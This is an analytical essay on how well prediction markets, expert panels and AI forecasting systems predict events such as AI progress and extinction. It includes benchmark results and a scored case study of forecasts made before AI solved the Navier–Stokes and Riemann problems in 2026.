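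*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason for interest rates to rise even more. In its model, AI takes over people's work, and households that are wealthier when it arrives control more of the AI labour. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, accepting lower returns on productive capital in exchange for a larger share of AI labour later. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such a change soon, but the result depends on the assumption that wealth will determine who controls AI.

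Investors who are sure the market is wrong may still struggle to profit from its error. They can bet on rising interest rates, but they gain only if other investors change their minds before extinction or something else makes money useless. The usual argument for trusting prices is that well-informed people get rich by correcting them, so that argument is weaker here than for most other economic forecasts.

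### A million resolved questions

Markets have a much better record on questions that do resolve. In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a study of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in the journal *PNAS*. Polymarket and Kalshi are large real-money exchanges, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 fields, with horizons from a few hours to several years. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time.

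NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that forecasts were well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, also stresses that calibration appears early, while information is still scarce. But a quarter of a contract's life may be only a few days, so this finding doesn't show that forecasts are reliable many years ahead.

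The study also found that the platforms consistently overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Lowering market forecasts about AI to correct for the technology result could make them worse. Panels and tournaments have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and a broad technology category can include many questions about delayed products and missed deadlines.

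Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor test of whether markets provide new information. A market that gave every team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A market that gave one team in each match a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated but far more informative. Its Brier score would be 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the first market.

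Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets did better than most, including a statistical model of deaths in armed conflict, but did not consistently beat sports betting odds. He also used Polymarket's trading records to test whether more money improves accuracy. Traders who win a bet tend to bet some of the winnings in other markets they follow, which gives those markets extra money for reasons unrelated to how predictable their outcomes are. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. People may still do better research if they expect a market to be large, but adding money to an AI market is unlikely to improve its forecast quickly.

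### How calibration changes with the time remaining

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each field and length of time before resolution, he fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If the intercept a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match the true frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The table gives some slopes for Kalshi.

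| Field | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | One week to one month | Over one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Prices further from resolution were generally too close to 50%, especially in politics. A political share that costs 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Polymarket's political prices showed the same pattern. The cost of tying up money could explain part of the gap in markets that last a year or more, but it is far too small to explain a gap of about 13 points over a week.

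These results look less favourable to markets than those in the *PNAS* study, partly because Le's overall error measure gives more weight to heavily traded contracts. By that measure, political prices were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with about two or less in the other fields. On Kalshi, large political trades also took place at less accurate prices than small ones. Many of the differences in the table are uncertain, because Le estimates that about half the variation between slopes is statistical noise.

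The study provides little guidance on extinction or general AI. It has no separate category for technology, and its longest period, "over one month", combines contracts with five weeks left and those with several years left. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the results don't cover the range where most extinction forecasts fall. Kalshi's prices can't go below 1 cent, so they can't distinguish a probability of 0.4% from one of 0.0001%.

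### Beyond a few years

No study of these exchanges can yet measure accuracy over decades. Le's Kalshi data begin in July 2021 and his Polymarket data in March 2023. The *PNAS* study covers ten years, so none of its forecasts can have been made more than ten years before the question resolved. Questions with a 2050 deadline appear in these data only if they resolved early, usually because the event happened.

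Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new analysis of long-range forecasts from researchers who had already done a large and unusually transparent one. The results of the new analysis were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

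Today's platforms will eventually provide better evidence, because they record exact probabilities and written criteria. Their record is still short, however, and Ahart (2026) reports in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that researchers question how accurate markets are on scientific subjects such as climate change and quantum computing.

### Questions about general AI

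Metaculus' question about the first general AI system avoids the problem of discounting, because forecasters don't have to buy anything. They compete for points and reputation, though they may wait many years for either. Manifold's version uses the same four-part test, so a difference between the two sites' forecasts should reflect their users and incentives rather than their definitions.

The forecast date for passing a test with several parts is later than the date for passing any one part. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 95% chance of passing each of the three desk-based parts by a certain year, and a 40% chance of assembling the model car. If the parts were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 34%. In practice they are linked, but the chance still can't exceed 40%, so the forecast depends mostly on robotics.

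A real-money exchange might prefer a simpler criterion, such as a named company announcing that it has built general AI. Anyone could check that quickly, though it has the same drawbacks as relying on a single judge. Employees who knew of the announcement in advance could also profit from it, which would make the price more accurate but might drive away other traders.

Deadlines also affect yes and no shares differently, because yes shares can pay out early. Suppose a trader thinks general AI has a 40% chance of arriving within 20 years and expects that, if it does arrive, it will take about five. A yes share would pay $1 after five years, so at 4% interest it is worth 33 cents today. A no share can't pay until the full 20 years have passed, so it is worth only 27 cents. If the exchange pays no interest, this trader should buy yes shares only below 33 cents and no shares only when the yes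 price is above 73 cents. A yes price of 60 cents could therefore last for years even if every trader thought the chance was 40%. If general AI greatly reduced the value of money, even 33 cents would be too much to pay for a yes share.

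## AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer almost any number of forecasting questions, while markets and panels are limited by the need for people with time and a reason to answer. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking one system for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system forecast 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes, and the answer cost $8. Most of these systems combine a large language model with a program that guides it through the research, for example by splitting up the question, running searches and averaging several attempts. The best now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but researchers know much less about how accurate their forecasts for 2050 are.

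### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems forecast real events before anyone knows the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a first set of 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank and reports forecasts from language models, members of the public and superforecasters. "Dataset" questions ask how a published series, such as a share price, will change. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

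In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI had the leading system (p = 0.41 for the remaining gap), followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, as did 17 entries in an early ranking on dataset questions.

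A high p-value means that the data don't show a clear difference between the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

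The more AI systems are entered in ForecastBench, the more likely it is that one will outrank the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who made this point. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the arithmetic supports the argument. If 100 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 2% chance of ranking above the superforecasters, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

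A more serious objection is that the systems may be copying. The organisers supply the current market price with each market question, so a system can score well by repeating a good price without doing any research. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August did worse than the market price, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the criticism applies to people as well. But copying does not help in forecasting extinction, because market prices are poor guides to the probability of distant and fatal events.

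### FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their records on the site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season. The bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

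If the bots gave probability b to what happened and the Pros gave it p, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(b/p).

The table gives the average scores from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and converts each into a typical difference in probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to the outcome, compared with the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
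| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be several percent better. Individually, the Pros still did slightly better than the bots. Four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, although Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

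Some doubters have changed their minds, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville, who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes this mainly to speed. A bot can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This speed is a huge advantage when the answer depends on published information, but probably a smaller one when it depends on how to weigh a few familiar arguments about AI.

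### Pooling bots

Larger teams of bots did worse. In summer 2026, a team of the best ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, meaning it typically gave the outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but results then worsened as teams grew to about 50 bots.

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that forecasters make different ones. If each bot's error has variance σ² and any two bots' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of m bots is

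σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten bots removes 18% of the variance and averaging 274 removes 19.9%. The other 264 bots therefore add almost nothing even if they are as good as the first ten, and they make the average worse if they are less accurate.

Different bots' forecasts are likely to be highly correlated, because many bots use the same models and read the same news. In a survey of bot makers after the spring season, the ten highest-ranked respondents outside Metaculus all used a recent version of GPT-5, and nine used GPT-5.4.

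Agreement between such systems therefore does little to justify extremizing, which assumes that forecasters hold partly separate evidence. Astral Codex Ten put the question about respiratory infections to a second system, which gave 8.8%, close to the first system's 7%. If both systems had started from 50% and found independent evidence, the right combined forecast would be 0.7%. If they had drawn the same conclusions from the same sources, it would be about 8%, and the second system would have added almost nothing. Organisers could find out which case is closer to the truth by measuring how often the systems make the same mistakes on resolved questions. But systems that make different mistakes about elections might still make the same one about general AI if they learned about it from the same texts.

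### Testing on past questions

Organisers who can't wait for outcomes might instead test AI systems on old questions, which is called backtesting. But the answers may have leaked into the test. For example, a model with training data up to 2026 can "predict" the 2024 US election from memory. Instructing it to ignore events after a cut-off date does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the cut-off. The paper proposes breaking the model's explanation into separate claims, checking when each became known, and basing the forecast only on claims known before the cut-off.

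Search engines leak answers too, even when researchers restrict the results to earlier dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose researchers use news reports from 2025 to write questions for a model that is meant to forecast as if it were 2024. If a company closed in between, reporters will have written less about it, so the researchers are less likely to ask about its 2025 results. A question about a company is therefore a clue that it survived. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which researchers could by now verify every possible answer.

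That rule excludes most of the questions that matter for AI risk. A question with a 2050 deadline can only have resolved by now if the answer is yes, and a backtest about human extinction would always give the best score to a forecast of zero.

### Consistency checks

Researchers can also score forecasts immediately by testing whether a model's answers are coherent, meaning that a single set of probabilities could produce them all. They ask the model several logically related questions in separate sessions, so that it can't adjust one answer to match another. They then treat each answer as the price of a bet and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if the answers are incoherent.

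Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example about the next day's change in a share price. A model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two numbers add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor can profit in three steps:

1. Buy a bet on a small fall and another on a small rise, each paying a third of a dollar, for 26.1 cents in total.
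2. Sell a bet on "one or the other", also paying a third of a dollar, for 27.2 cents.
3. Wait for the result. If the price makes a small move, one of the first two bets pays exactly what the bettor owes on the third. If it doesn't, nobody owes anything.

Either way, the bettor keeps 1.1 cents. In general, the score is the largest value of

min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

that a bettor can reach with total stakes of one dollar. Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet that the bettor sells), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The score is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up.

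This measure treats a gap of one percentage point in the same way at 50% as at 0.1%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a logarithmic version that is stricter near the ends of the scale. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the certain profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 50% to a question and 60% to its negation give a score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. A model that gave human extinction 0.1% and survival 98% would also fail, with a score of 0.012, although its answers add up to less than two percentage points short of 100%.

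### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on language models from 2024, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for some of the checks. A high positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

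| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same answer to the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
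| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets, but some other checks were almost useless, including the rule that links a forecast to its cruxes. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models generally do better on tests. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with no forecasting in it, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The combined consistency score had only slightly stronger correlations.

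Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link between coherence and accuracy on share prices among 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the models' accuracy varied so little that only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed significantly. Coherence varied about a hundredfold and depended heavily on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make answers ten times less coherent, and even a news headline about the company made them worse.

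*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more positive, reporting that most models already reliably handle mutually exclusive and nested events. This is compatible with Andrews and Sarkar's results, since they found more incoherence when their questions linked several days or companies. Forecasts of AI risk usually involve chains of linked events, so they resemble these harder questions.

A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. If it answers 50% to everything, it passes the checks on opposites, rewording and expected evidence. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers did better on the checks the researchers had targeted, but were not reliably more accurate. Developers who trained a model to pass such checks might therefore destroy the correlation between consistency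 and accuracy that makes the checks useful.

Consistency checks can expose a careless forecaster, but they can't show which of two careful forecasters is right. This limitation is severe for extinction, because one model could give it a probability of 0.1% and another 30%, and both could have perfect consistency scores. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

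### Conditional questions

AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse. The specialists he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems were gradually improving but still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

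The Freeciv experiments by Lee and colleagues give some idea of why. The 24 models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when they were told a fact about the rest of the game that should have changed an event's probability by more than five percentage points. Yet the revised forecasts were no more accurate on average than the originals, and they were clearly less accurate when the fact concerned an earlier value of the quantity being forecast.

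Most of the models' error had little to do with the condition. Their average squared distance from the true conditional probability was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's unconditional probability but ignored the condition would have scored 0.015. The models mainly had a poor sense of how these games usually go, and a simple average from other games beat all of them. Lee and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning settings and gave the models no research tools, so the best forecasting systems would probably do better. Still, the result suggests that a poor forecast of an AI law's effects may come from a poor understanding of AI politics in general, which practice with conditional questions would not fix.

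### Rare events and rapid change

Lee and colleagues also tested rare events, using a version of the city-building game SimCity that runs without a player. Across 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. Part of this gap would appear even with a well-calibrated forecaster, because the researchers selected the questions for their low true probabilities and the models saw only a summary of each city. But missing information can't fully explain the gap, because eight of the 24 models did worse than a simple average from other cities.

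The models made the opposite mistake with quantities that grow, forecasting values that were too low. The actual value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, it did so 56% of the time when the forecast was for 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, where the actual number exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead.

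AI systems have underestimated AI progress too. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The AI forecasters' instructions may contribute to such errors. Metaculus tells its own bots in their standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Sempere suspects that superforecasters bring the same habit to questions about AI.

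People who consult AI forecasting systems have to decide when to overrule them. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies were putting money and effort into such a treaty, rejected these forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He admitted that this looked bad, since it was the first time the forecasts had challenged his own views.

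AI systems' known tendency to overestimate rare events would make their estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction too high, while their tendency to underestimate AI progress could make them too low. Nobody has measured how large either effect is on questions of this kind, so there is no sound basis for correcting the estimates in either direction.

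## A sudden outcome that arrived: AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September AI solved one. Surveys, panels, forecasting platforms and individuals had all produced numerical forecasts of the event beforehand, so these can be compared with the outcome. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of extinction or general AI.

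### Two problems in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite values. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts.

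On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*), too long to check quickly by reading. But Alpöge and Claude had also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the proof by 25 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

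The public had some warning. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. In September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that a second solution might be near. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement that day and ends on 16 November, four days before he told the public. Outsiders who made forecasts in the last week therefore lacked the most important evidence.

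### The forecasts on record

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a median forecast of about 2054.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The question also counts solutions that AI substantially helped to produce. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the event can't show which group forecasts better. Individual experts differed much more. For 2027, the middle half answered between 3% and 20%, and a tenth answered 44.5% or more.

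Todd, a panellist, gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose reasoning the Forecasting Research Institute published, gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

Panellists disagreed about whom to trust. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about them. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his own forecast. The year and a half ended in July 2026, about two months before a rival company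 announced a solution. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but his timing was much more accurate than the survey's.

Forecasting platforms asked several versions of the question:

- A Manifold market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, stood at 24% in April 2025. Its title gave a deadline of the end of 2028, but it was due to close at the end of 2027.
- isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem, whenever that happened. They gave 38% in November 2025.
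- Metaculus users who forecast when AI would solve a problem independently and have the proof published in a journal had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. Only 17 people took part.
- Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counted solutions by anyone, human or machine. It stood at 58% after it had closed to new forecasts.

After the Riemann proof, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that one week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz supports this by reproducing the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement, and Häggström also gives 2035 as the central estimate. Mowshowitz adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected the proof somewhat earlier. The forecast date had already moved up from the 2040s since July. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a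 month before the announcement.

### Why the forecasts are hard to rank

A forecast of 5% looks worse than one of 10% after the event happens, but these two forecasts covered very different lengths of time. One way to compare them is to find the constant yearly chance h that would produce each forecast. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event within T years, then

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

| Forecasters | Date | What had to happen | Forecast | Constant yearly chance |
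|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Median about 2054 | 2% |
| Manifold traders | April 2025 | AI solves one by the end of 2027 | 24% | 10% |
| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists by the end of 2027 | 10% | 4% |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 | 7% |
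| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% | 8% to 14% |
| Metaculus users | November 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2035 | 8% |

By this measure, the summer forecast of 5% implied faster progress than the experts' 10%, because it covered only the last few months of 2026. The summer forecasters also had almost a year more of evidence, so they should have done better.

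The conversion can't remove the differences in the questions' wording. Only some questions allowed human help. Some counted a solution to any of the six unsolved problems, while the last question in the table required a particular problem and accepted a human solution. A constant yearly chance also poorly describes what many forecasters believed, since someone who expected AI to improve would have given later years a higher chance.

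### Scoring the miss

The summer forecast is the easiest to score because its deadline is close and Alexander describes the event as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He mentions the figure only in passing and doesn't give the question's resolution criteria, so the scores below assume that a sound, announced solution counts.

A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95², or 0.90, and a log score of ln 0.05, or −3.0. A rival who said 30% would have scored 0.49 and −1.2. The rival gave the event six times as much probability, so the likelihood ratio is six to one in the rival's favour. Someone who had thought the 5% forecaster three times as likely as the rival to be the better guide should now think the rival twice as likely.

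This is a substantial change, but it depends on the rival having said 30% only once. Suppose the rival had said 30% at the start of every year from 2020, and the other forecaster had said 5% each time. Each year without a solution favours the 5% forecaster by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36 to one. Over the six years from 2020 to 2025, this compounds to 6.2 to one, which slightly more than cancels the rival's gain in 2026. Evaluators therefore also need to know what forecasters said about earlier years. For example, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasters was 1%, and they were right to consider it very unlikely.

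Forecasts for very short periods can also look worse than they are. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about a 0.15% chance that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis in the week of the announcement, if every week was equally likely. A forecaster whose median was only 18 months away would have given that week about 0.9%. That forecaster was much closer to the right date but would have given the week only about six times the probability that Metaculus did, and both would have been very surprised by the timing.

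The log score penalises Claude's own forecast much more heavily. Mowshowitz reports that the model gave a 0.05% chance over 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median implies about 0.9% over the same period. If both forecasts are counted as misses, Claude's log score is −7.6 and the Metaculus median's is −4.7, but their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.999 and 0.982. Claude later said its biggest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved within 40 days unless something has prompted them.

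### Many forecasters, one surprise

More than 1,000 researchers in one survey and 277 experts in another mostly gave low probabilities or late dates. These forecasts all concerned the same development, so they should not be counted as more than a thousand separate failures. As with the teams of bots, adding forecasters who make the same mistakes adds little information. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the 277 experts would count as about 1.1 independent forecasters. Their agreement does show that the mistake was not peculiar to one person, and it suggests that something in their shared evidence or reasoning misled them, such as the belief that mathematics at this level needs a kind of creativity that language models lack.

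The two solutions also shouldn't count as independent evidence, because both followed from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability. If the 5% forecaster and the 30% rival had given those probabilities to each problem separately, and the problems were unrelated, the two solutions would favour the rival by 36 to one. With a shared cause, the correct ratio could be close to six to one. For the same reason, the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October add less evidence than hundreds of unrelated results would, but they do make it harder to explain the September result as a lucky choice of problem.

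### Announcement, proof check or prize

Whether these forecasts were wrong also depends on when a problem counts as solved. The earliest possible date is the announcement. A stricter rule would wait for a computer to check the proof. This happened within five days for the Riemann hypothesis, but Todd noted in late October that nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes result and that doing so could take several years.

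A third possibility is to wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". After the Riemann proof, some reports said that the institute was withholding the prize until people understood the proof. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, comes close to saying this but announces no decision. It accepts that a proof has been "found and formally verified", and predicts an arduous journey "to the required state of rigorous human understanding".

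The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication, a two-year wait, general acceptance among mathematicians and a final review, but does not mention understanding. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people examines it, and the institute then decides whether to award a prize.

In its December statement, the institute says that broad acceptance "flows from understanding", linking the new requirement to the existing one for general acceptance. It also acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal proof checking was much less developed. Only the institute can interpret or change them, so anyone forecasting the prize has to predict the decisions of a small organisation that keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years.

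The institute may also decline to award a prize for a correct solution if it can't settle who deserves the credit. That could easily happen with Navier–Stokes. Palazzolo describes mathematicians accusing OpenAI of trying to upstage them, and OpenAI has said that it won't seek the prize. The rules don't require an application, but the two-year wait can't begin until somebody publishes the solution in a suitable outlet.

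Some critics reject the proof check as a criterion. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The doubt about correctness is weak, because Lean checks each step and people outside Anthropic have confirmed the result. The complaint about understanding is much stronger, but it concerns the purpose of mathematics. A forecasting question about what AI can do should therefore resolve on the proof check, though one about what mathematicians have learned should resolve later.

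The choice of criterion completely changes the score of the summer forecast.

| What settles the question | When a 2026 solution meets the criterion | Brier score for a 5% forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | September 2026 | 0.90 |
| Computer-checked proof | November 2026 | 0.90 |
| Refereed publication | When referees accept the paper | 0.0025 if that takes until 2027 |
| Recognition by the Clay Institute | Late 2028 at the earliest | 0.0025 |

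LEAP chose the last criterion. Unless the institute changes its rules, the question for 2027 will resolve as no, although AI has solved two of the problems. The experts' median of 10% will then have a Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% will have 0.0004. Mayland set his forecast for 2027 close to zero because of the two-year wait. The question for 2030 may also resolve as no. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the proof was published, and a similar delay would push the prize for a proof published in 2027 to 2034. A panellist who gave 1% for 2030 because they believed AI could never do such mathematics might therefore get an excellent score.

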